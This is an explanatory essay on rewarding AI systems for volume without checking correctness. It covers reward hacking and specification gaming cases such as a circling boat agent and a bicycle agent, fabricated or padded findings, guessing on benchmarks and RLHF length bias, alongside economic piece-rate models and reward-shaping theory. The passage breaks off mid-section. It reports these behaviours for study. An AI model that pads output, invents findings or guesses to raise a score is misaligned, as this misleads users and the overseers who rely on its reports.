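# Rewarding AI systems for how much they produce without checking whether it is correct

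## What it means to reward volume without checking correctness

A volume reward is a score that rises with the number or length of an AI system's outputs, whether or not they are correct. Such scores appeal to developers who train and grade AI systems because a short program can count the words in an answer or the findings in a report, while deciding whether they are right may take an expert, an answer key or an experiment. But padding, guesses and false claims raise a count as much as good work does and usually take less work to produce, so training against such a score tends to produce more of them. A related problem remains when developers check each output but don't penalize wrong ones, because an extra guess can then raise the score but never lower it.

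### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by drawing each next piece of text at random from a set of probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Reinforcement learning uses that variation. For each question, a training program samples several outputs, gives each a number called the reward, and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs, is called the policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search that produces one candidate policy after another and tends to move towards those with higher reward, with no guarantee of reaching the best one.

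Suppose a model is trained to review a document and report what is wrong with it, and the reward is the number of findings. Eight sampled reviews contain between three and eleven findings each. The update makes the review with eleven findings more likely, along with whatever behavior produced it, which may have been close reading, splitting one fault into three, or inventing faults. Training can't distinguish between these behaviors because the reward depends only on the number of findings.

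Test scores push models in the same direction even when they are used only for grading and not for training, though more slowly, because developers try many variants of a model and keep the ones that score well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that test scores steer the choice of data, architectures and algorithms in this way.

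The developers want the review to produce true and useful findings, but no program can measure that directly, so they reward a measurable proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the usual proxies by whether the score comes from human preferences (as predicted by a second model, called a reward model), the judgments of another AI model, or a verifier. A verifier, taken broadly, is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker, a model or a person. Wang and colleagues argue that every such proxy reduces a rich objective to one number, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. A bare count is about as severe a case as one could construct, because twenty true findings and twenty invented ones both score 20.

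Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, noted that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The common wording of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, more careful reviewers may well write longer lists when nobody is aiming for a high count, but that correlation has no reason to hold once the count is the target.

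### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means raising the reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure. The standard example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues first formally defined the idea. In their definition, a true reward and a proxy reward form a hackable pair if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

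Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans the attic alone earns 1, and a robot that cleans the other two rooms earns 0, although the second has done twice as much. This proxy reward is hackable, because a robot can earn more while doing less of value. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but not hackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the reward while lowering the true value. A reward can therefore leave something out without being hackable, but this is rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely among actions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when one of the two is constant.

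That makes "hackable" a very broad term. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not show whether the trained policy does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a narrower test, under which training has hacked the reward if the trained policy does worse on the true objective than the policy it started from. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, for instance, autonomous vehicles blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely, and the result was worse than ordinary human driving. By this standard, a longer list of findings is reward hacking only if the extra false findings do more harm than the extra true ones do good. A count of findings cannot show whether this is so, because it does not measure how much harm a false finding does.

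### Three ways to pay for a list

There are three simple rules for paying a policy that hands in a list of findings:

- The volume reward pays 1 for every item.
- The checked count pays 1 for every item that the verifier finds correct, and nothing for the rest.
- The third rule pays 1 for a correct item and subtracts a penalty, L, for a wrong one.

An item left off the list earns 0 under all three.

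Say the policy has 20 candidate findings. Five of them are 90% likely to be right, five are 50% likely, and ten are long shots at 10%. Assume for now that the verifier makes no mistakes. Handing in all 20 gives 4.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 8 right findings on average, and 12 wrong ones. The average reward for handing in the best five, the best ten or the whole list is then:

| Findings listed | Right | Wrong | Volume reward | Checked count | L = 1 | L = 3 |
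|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best five | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Best ten | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| All twenty | 8 | 12 | 20 | 8 | −4 | −28 |

The volume reward and the checked count assign the list different values, but a policy maximises either one by handing in everything. The ten long shots contain on average one right finding and nine wrong ones, so they add 1 to the checked count. With L = 1, the same ten lower the reward by 8 points, so a policy that maximises its reward drops them. Including the middle five makes no difference, because they break even. With L = 3, each of the middle five lowers the reward by a point, and only the best five are worth listing.

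Precision is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct answers that it gives. If the 20 candidates include every correct answer, listing all 20 instead of the best five raises recall from about 56% to 100% but lowers precision from 90% to 40%. Rewarding the checked count rewards the gain in recall without penalizing the loss of precision.

### The threshold

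The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let p be the chance that an item is right. Listing it earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so it is worth listing when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L).

With no penalty the threshold is zero and anything with some chance of being right goes in. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Read backwards, a developer who wants items only above a confidence t should charge L = t/(1 − t). (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the 2026 article, print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. This is a slip; the formula gives 3.)

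Penalizing errors to control when a system answers is an old idea, which Kalai and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow. They also show that giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t).

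When a single question is graded right or wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The grader gives 1 to at least one possible answer and 0 to every version of "I don't know". Because the number of possible answers is finite, at least one of them has some chance of earning the point. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. Students who answer every question on a multiple-choice exam, even when unsure, are using the same reasoning.

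On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never declined. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher when only correct answers count, but if each error loses a point, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

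This comparison shows how a test ranks two finished models. It doesn't show that the scoring made either of them guess, and wrong answers have other sources. A model learns to predict text before it receives any reward, and Kalai and colleagues show that this stage alone should leave errors even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) rightly notes that their analysis identifies both lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as contributors but does not separate the two by experiment. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, study the incentive more directly. They report that training on right-or-wrong rewards, which don't penalize guessing, often makes a model's confidence a worse guide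 to its accuracy and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of problem.

### Choosing the penalty, and knowing p

Anthropic has used a "net score" of +1, 0 and −1, which sets the threshold at 50%, but no single L suits every use. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, contrasts a wrong expansion of an obscure acronym with a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. The harm from the same kind of error also depends on the setting. A mistaken birthday is harmless in small talk but may be dangerous in a hospital that uses it to match patients to treatments. A penalty can also be too high. In the example above, any L over 9 makes an empty list score best, which leaves 4.5 good findings unreported. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose writing the penalty into the question, so that the same model can guess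 freely in one setting and hold back in another.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer helps only as far as the model can estimate p. In the same study, researchers tested four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA and stated the scoring in the prompt. With L = 1, all four scored higher than they did without the statement, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. With L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. This means that many of their answers fell short of the stated threshold.

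One response is to train the estimate itself. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence with each answer and add a Brier score to the reward, which subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly, but this doesn't necessarily shorten the list. If an answer has chance p of being right and the model says so, the expected reward is p², which is 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 for the three groups of findings. Because all three are positive, a model rewarded this way for each finding would still submit all 20, with "10%" written beside the last ten. The low-confidence findings have to be filtered out afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with the same threshold as before, keeping an answer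 if its stated confidence reaches t and abstaining otherwise.

### Two separate defects

A volume reward lacks both a check and a penalty, and adding only one does not make up for the lack of the other. With a perfect check but no penalty, the reward is the number of correct findings, and the policy still scores highest by submitting all 20 findings, 12 of them wrong. With a penalty but no check, every finding has to be penalized equally. The policy still lists everything if the penalty is half a point per finding, and lists nothing if it is two points. The penalty cannot target the findings that are unlikely to be correct, because only a check distinguishes them from the rest.

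An imperfect check weakens the penalty too. Suppose the verifier accepts every right finding but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones (its false positives). A wrong finding then earns 1 with probability f and loses L with probability 1 − f, so on average it stops losing points once f reaches L/(1 + L), the same fraction as before. The penalty is cancelled when the verifier passes half of all wrong findings if L = 1, or three quarters if L = 3. During training, f may rise, because the update makes accepted outputs more likely, including wrong ones. Wang and colleagues expect strong optimisation to push a policy towards the outputs that an evaluator misjudges. Long answers may be among them, since Kalai and colleagues mention that language models acting as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

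Leaving out a penalty for wrong outputs is sometimes reasonable. If a reliable proof checker discards every failed attempt before anyone reads it, a wrong attempt wastes little more than computing time, and a policy that tries everything is doing what its developers want. The missing penalty becomes a defect when wrong outputs reach someone who acts on them or has to sort through them.

The units developers count have changed along with AI systems. Until about 2020, developers mostly counted points and partial progress in games and simulated tasks. Training from human preferences then rewarded longer answers, though nobody had set out to count words. From 2023 researchers counted facts and correct answers, and from 2024 they also counted reasoning steps, answers that pass an automatic check, and faults found in the work of other people or models. Since 2025 they have also counted tool calls,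 citations, checklist items, and the finished code, bug reports and papers that AI agents produce.

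## Piece rates and rewards for partial progress before language models (1975 to 2020)

Employers paid workers by how much they produced long before AI developers rewarded systems that way, and management scholars and economists described the problems this causes. In 1975 the American management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which collects cases of organizations that reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research.

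In one of Kerr's cases, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay claims accurately and judged their accuracy by counting returned payments and letters of complaint. Customers complain when they are underpaid but rarely when they are overpaid, so the company in effect had a verifier that missed most overpayments. The company also tracked how quickly clerks settled claims, so a clerk who wrote to a doctor to clear up a doubtful claim lost time and gained nothing. New clerks soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

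Kerr partly blamed managers' preference for simple, countable standards, which he thought could work in predictable jobs but tended to displace the real goal in others. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can then make sense to reward one while hoping for the other. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes later accounting research for reducing Kerr's advice to the design of pay schemes, as if measuring and paying for the right thing were enough to get it.

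Kerr's cases show that rewarding a count can distort work, but they don't show by how much, or when an employer would do better to stop paying for the count. Answering those questions requires a model of how workers respond to the reward.

### A worker with a measured and an unmeasured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic model of how piece rates (fixed payments per item) can lower quality. Earlier models of incentive pay gave the worker a single task and predicted far more incentive pay than firms use. The new model allowed for jobs with several parts. A factory worker, for example, should produce many items and also make them well. If the employer can easily count the items but can't easily judge their quality, a piece rate may raise output but lower quality.

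Their other main example is the debate at the time over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests, and that a fixed wage would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students answers to questions on the statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

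A simplified version of the model shows how the distortion arises. A worker chooses how much to produce, q, and how much care to take, c, so as to maximize

bq + vc − (q² + c²)/2 − kqc.

The employer pays b for each unit produced. Each unit of care is worth v to the worker for reasons other than pay, such as pride in the job. The term (q² + c²)/2 is the cost of effort, which rises faster the more the worker does. When k is above zero, the last term makes care more costly as output rises, and vice versa.

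The worker adds output until one more unit costs as much as it pays, and does the same with care. This gives b = q + kc and v = c + kq. Solving the two equations gives

q = (b − kv)/(1 − k²) and c = (v − kb)/(1 − k²),

provided that neither comes out negative. With k = 0.5 and v = 1, the worker responds to the piece rate as follows:

| Piece rate b | Output q | Care c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
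| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling the piece rate from 1 to 2 triples output and eliminates care. The worker's pride, v, stays at 1 in every row. Care falls because the extra output makes it harder to take care, and each additional unit of output displaces half a unit of care. An employer who looked only at production figures would think the scheme had succeeded.

The damage depends on k. If k is zero, then q = b and c = v, and the employer can raise the piece rate without reducing care. If k is negative, so that careful work makes production easier, a higher piece rate increases care, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that this strengthens the case for paying one. A reward for volume therefore reduces quality only when the two compete for the same effort, as they would for a model that can invent three findings with the effort needed to confirm one.

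### When the best piece rate is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the piece rate that an employer should choose, counting both the employer's gains and the worker's costs. In the simplified version, for a worker who does at least some of both kinds of work, their formula becomes

b = (x − ky) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²)).

Here x is the value to the employer of one more unit of output, y is the value of one more unit of care, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the count. Random error exposes the worker to luck, so more of it lowers the best rate, but it can't bring the rate to zero because it appears only in the denominator. The rate reaches zero when the numerator does, which happens when the care that a unit of output displaces is worth as much as the output.

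Suppose that k is 0.5, the count is exact, and a unit of output is worth 2. The best piece rate is 1.5 if a unit of care is worth 1, and 1 if it is worth 2. If care is worth 4, the formula gives a rate of zero. Above 4, the rate is negative, so the employer would charge the worker for producing. But if the worker can avoid the charge by producing less without losing anything, the employer can do no better than a piece rate of zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this can happen even when the employer can measure output perfectly and wants more of it. Measuring output more precisely doesn't help, because the harm comes from what the employer can't measure.

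The case against a piece rate is even stronger when the worker divides a single pool of attention between the tasks. In the simplified model this is k = 1, where the cost of effort depends only on the total, q + c, so the worker puts all effort into whichever task pays more. With v = 1, the worker puts all effort into care at a piece rate of 0.99 and all of it into output at a rate of 1.01.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this version to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and homeowners hate them. The homeowner can measure the completion date but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the model assumes that the job is worth nothing without some of those qualities. With any bonus for speed, the contractor would attend only to speed, so a flat fee is better, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Commercial construction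 contracts often include such clauses, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. This evidence is suggestive at best, and the economists concede in a footnote that homeowners may change the design so often that a deadline would mean little.

This result also depends on the model's assumption that people on a fixed wage willingly work up to some limit and let the employer decide how to divide that work. Without that assumption, workers whose pay didn't depend on output could produce nothing.

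Other remedies keep the piece rate. Manufacturers that use piece rates often monitor quality carefully as well. This protects quality, but workers may then neglect whatever the employer still doesn't measure, for example by misusing shared machines or failing to maintain them. An employer can also divide the work between two people, giving one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weak incentives.

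Another option is to make the worker bear the unmeasured losses. Fast-food franchisees, who owned the future value of their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that their theory may also explain why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

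### Agents that collected the bonus and missed the goal

An AI agent that learns from scratch is like a worker with v = 0, who takes no pride in careful work. In the simplified model, such a worker takes no care at any piece rate as long as k is above zero. Similarly, the agent has no reason to do anything the developers leave out of the reward.

Developers nevertheless had a good reason to reward partial progress. An agent begins by acting more or less at random, so if it is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal, it may never get there and never receive a reward to learn from. Developers added small rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

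Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent in simulation to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, according to their report as quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

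The agent could earn points by circling because the reward didn't subtract progress that it later undid. Suppose it earns a point for each meter it gains on a distant goal. One lap of a circle with a radius of 30 meters takes it 60 meters closer and then 60 meters back, so it earns 60 points per lap. If it also lost a point for each meter it moved away, the lap would earn zero. A verifier checking each meter towards the goal would have found nothing wrong, because each was real progress.

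Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe another case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Unlike in the previous cases, the developers of the boat-racing agent from the definition of reward hacking above did not add the misleading reward. In the game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the developers assumed a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and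 went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. Score and progress probably do go together among players who try to finish, but the agent was not trying to finish, so the correlation failed, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, having people evaluate the agent's attempts, and training on many similar games so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. It noted that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also warned that these methods may have flaws. For example, a reward inferred from many racing games might treat driving off the road as a minor fault in a setting where it is dangerous.

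In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published *Specification gaming*, drawing on a catalogue of about 60 such cases that they had gathered from earlier lists and other researchers. One robot was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, but it turned the red block upside down instead. Other examples don't involve counting. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the conference version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues, mentions an artificially evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A catalogue like this shows that the problem occurs in many kinds of system, but it can't show how often, because people report surprising failures and have little reason to report a reward that worked.

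Some developers responded by avoiding bonuses. In *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions from a competition to make a simulated skeleton walk, one team explains that the original reward penalized not moving so lightly that its agents stood still. The team multiplied that penalty by eight, up to a maximum of 12, so that standing still scored slightly below zero while moving at the right speed still scored 10. It then added penalties for faults such as stiff knees and crossed legs. It used only penalties for these additions because trials with positive rewards had led the agent towards what the team called "fake rewards". The team capped the extra penalties at 9 in total, so an agent moving at the right speed always kept at least one point.

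An agent can raise its score by collecting bonuses, but the best it can do with penalties is avoid them. Penalties can still give the agent a reason to end an attempt early, if it can do so and continuing would score below zero. This is also one team's account of its own tuning, not a controlled comparison.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng and colleagues found a general rule for adding bonuses without changing which behavior is best. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

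F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. If γ = 1, delayed rewards count in full and the bonus is the change in potential. The agent then gains the difference when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount if it moves back.

Klassen illustrates the rule with a row of four positions that lead to a goal. An agent loses 1 point for each move left or right and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right between positions. The agent can then loop between two neighboring positions, earning 3 points and losing 2 on each loop. If the developer instead assigns the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, a move to the right between positions still earns a bonus of 3, but a move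 to the left now loses 3.

| Behavior | No bonus | Bonus for moving right | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop, right and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| From the first position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| The same journey with one loop on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With the simple bonus, every loop adds a point, so an agent can always do better by going around once more before reaching the goal. If the bonuses are based on potentials, they cancel around the loop, and each loop loses 2 points, as it did without bonuses. The direct journey scores 106 rather than 97 because the agent moves from a potential of 0 to one of 9. Every route from the same start to the same end collects those 9 points, so the shortest route is still the best.

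The cancelling also works when γ is below 1, though less obviously. Call the states that the agent visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second counts γ times as much because it comes a step later, which makes it γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). When the two are added, the terms with Φ(s₁) disappear. After n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. If the agent continues indefinitely and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

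If γ = 0.9 and an agent moves from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 6 and back, the move out gives a bonus of 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. The move back gives 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, which is discounted to −2.97 because it comes one step later. The loop's bonuses therefore add up to −0.57, not zero. The later bonuses from the starting state total −3, or −2.43 after two steps of discounting, so the agent collects −0.57 − 2.43 = −3 in all. An agent that never entered the loop would also collect −3.

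Potential-based bonuses don't change the best policy because they shift the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and does as well as possible afterwards. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. The bonuses change each Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the actions in a state keep their order. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

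Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the developer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result to describe every change to a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged.

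The rule allows rewarding partial progress, provided the agent can't be rewarded twice for the same progress. In one of the paper's experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. The potential rose by a fifth of the estimated total journey with each new flag. Because the state recorded which flags the agent had collected, the agent could not raise the potential again by returning to an old one.

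A good potential also speeds up learning, because the agent gets early feedback on whether a move was useful. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward the best policy would earn from there, but a developer who knew that number would already have solved most of the problem. In practice, developers use a rough estimate, such as one based on the distance to the goal.

### What the theorem does not cover

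The theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses don't change which policy is best under the original reward, but that policy may not be what the developers want. If the original reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon beats finishing the race, and it still will after potential-based bonuses are added. A potential-based bonus would have avoided the bicycle's problem, because there the original goal was right and only the added bonus was wrong.

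The theorem also covers only which policy is best, so it does not guarantee that training will find that policy. Training time is limited, and a poor potential can send an agent in an unhelpful direction for much of it.

Without discounting, an agent's total bonus is the potential of its last state minus that of its first. If attempts can end in several places, such as at the goal or in a crash just short of it, the agent can keep a bonus by ending where the potential is high. The undiscounted version of the theorem therefore assumes that every policy eventually reaches a single end state, and the standard formula sets the potential there to zero.

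This last condition has a direct consequence for rewarding volume. Let the potential be the number of findings in a review so far. Each new finding then earns a point, but at the end of the review the potential returns to zero and the policy pays every point back. A count can guide training in this way without changing which review is best, but only because the policy can't keep the points. A volume reward lets the policy keep them. (Some rewards for reasoning steps in language models cancel in the same way.)

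*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on bonuses that are simpler than potential-based ones and don't preserve the best policy. Several studies had reported that potential-based bonuses speed up learning, but typically in grid worlds or other small systems. The successes in robotics show that the simpler bonuses don't always lead to endless circling. A developer who watches the robot can notice the circling and change the bonus.

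### Optimizing a measure that leaves something out

Potential-based shaping assumes that a correct reward already exists. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021, first presented at a conference in 2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when the reward leaves out some of what people value. Their model resembles the model of a worker with a measured and an unmeasured task, but it allows any number of tasks and its agent never stops improving its score.

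The world in their model has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The developers give an agent a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can be. The developers know nothing else about how the agent will behave.

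Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy, so the agent would not have finished optimizing.

The gains in the measured attributes might outweigh the losses, but the paper's second theorem shows when they cannot. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, full optimization of the proxy will bring total value down to any given level, however low, or below it. This is true of every incomplete proxy of the kind studied, provided that, roughly, no attribute can become unlimited in either direction while the total stays above a fixed level. That condition holds when each further unit of revenue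 requires giving up more than the last. It fails if, for example, each unit of revenue always requires giving up exactly one unit of something equally valuable, because the agent can then trade one for the other forever without changing the total.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, which stands for the limited attention of users and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the site starts with levels of 2, 2, 6 and 6, and that no level can fall below zero:

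| State of the site | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the site passes through the balanced state on its way to the maximum, the total value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises throughout. Designers who checked the results early would conclude that the proxy worked, and they would be right up to that point. The final loss is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem's conclusion of unlimited harm applies only when the omitted attributes can fall very far, which depends on the case.

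The cleaning robot described by Skalse and colleagues did no such harm by skipping the kitchen, because it cleaned another room of equal value instead. The recommender, however, keeps trading one attribute for another, and each trade is worse than the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first makes the reward depend on the whole state of the world, including what the proxy omits, so that the agent avoids side effects. If the website must keep diversity and well-being at 6, it can still use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, for a total value of about 19.5. If the site had started with no spare resources, the same restriction would have prevented any improvement.

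In the second remedy, people change the proxy at regular intervals, depending on how the agent has distributed resources so far. The website's designers might reward revenue and engagement until diversity had visibly fallen, and then switch to another proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, this can produce value for people even if the agent behaves as badly as the model allows.

Both remedies require someone to notice when an omitted attribute is falling. That may be difficult for well-being, which the designers left out because they could hardly measure it. Still, it may be easier to notice that something has become worse than to write a complete formula for it. A person watching the bicycle go around in circles, for example, could have noticed the problem.

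A more recent method requires less knowledge of what the proxy omits. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) has the agent pursue the proxy while staying close to some reference behavior, and reports better results than existing methods in realistic simulations. On the website, the agent would increase revenue somewhat but stop before diversity and well-being collapsed. The method needs a reference that already behaves acceptably. A language model trained on human writing can provide one, but an agent learning to ride a bicycle from scratch could not.

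## Longer answers under training from human preferences (2020 to 2026)

Developers of language models already used the remedy of pursuing a proxy while staying close to acceptable behavior. To make answers more helpful, they asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and trained the language model to score well on that reward model. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not explicitly reward length, yet it tended to make answers longer. Stiennon and colleagues noticed the effect in summarization models in 2020. Singhal, Xu and colleagues wrote in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that researchers had largely dismissed it as a by-product of the training algorithm.

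### From choices between two answers to a reward

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Let r₁ and r₂ be the numbers for two answers to the same question. The standard assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that a person prefers the first answer with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

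If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The data include those choices but not the reasons for them. If longer answers win slightly more often, length helps predict the winner, so the reward model learns to give points for it.

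In WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 comparisons between long answers to questions, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Suppose this rate holds for answers that are 50 tokens longer than their rivals (a token is a word or part of one). A reward model fits it best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher. If the model adds 0.23 points for every 50 tokens, an answer that is 500 tokens longer scores 2.3 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 91%. Nobody expressed a preference that strong, and the data may not contain any pair with such a large gap in length.

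Training a policy to maximize this reward makes the bias toward longer answers worse. People who choose the longer answer 56% of the time are clearly deciding mostly on other grounds, but the policy benefits from every extra sentence that raises its score.

To limit how far training changes the model, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It applies to every kind of change, so it slows improvement as well as padding.

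### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy keeps raising its score on a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

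They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is the gold score relative to that policy, these curves fit the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
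- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

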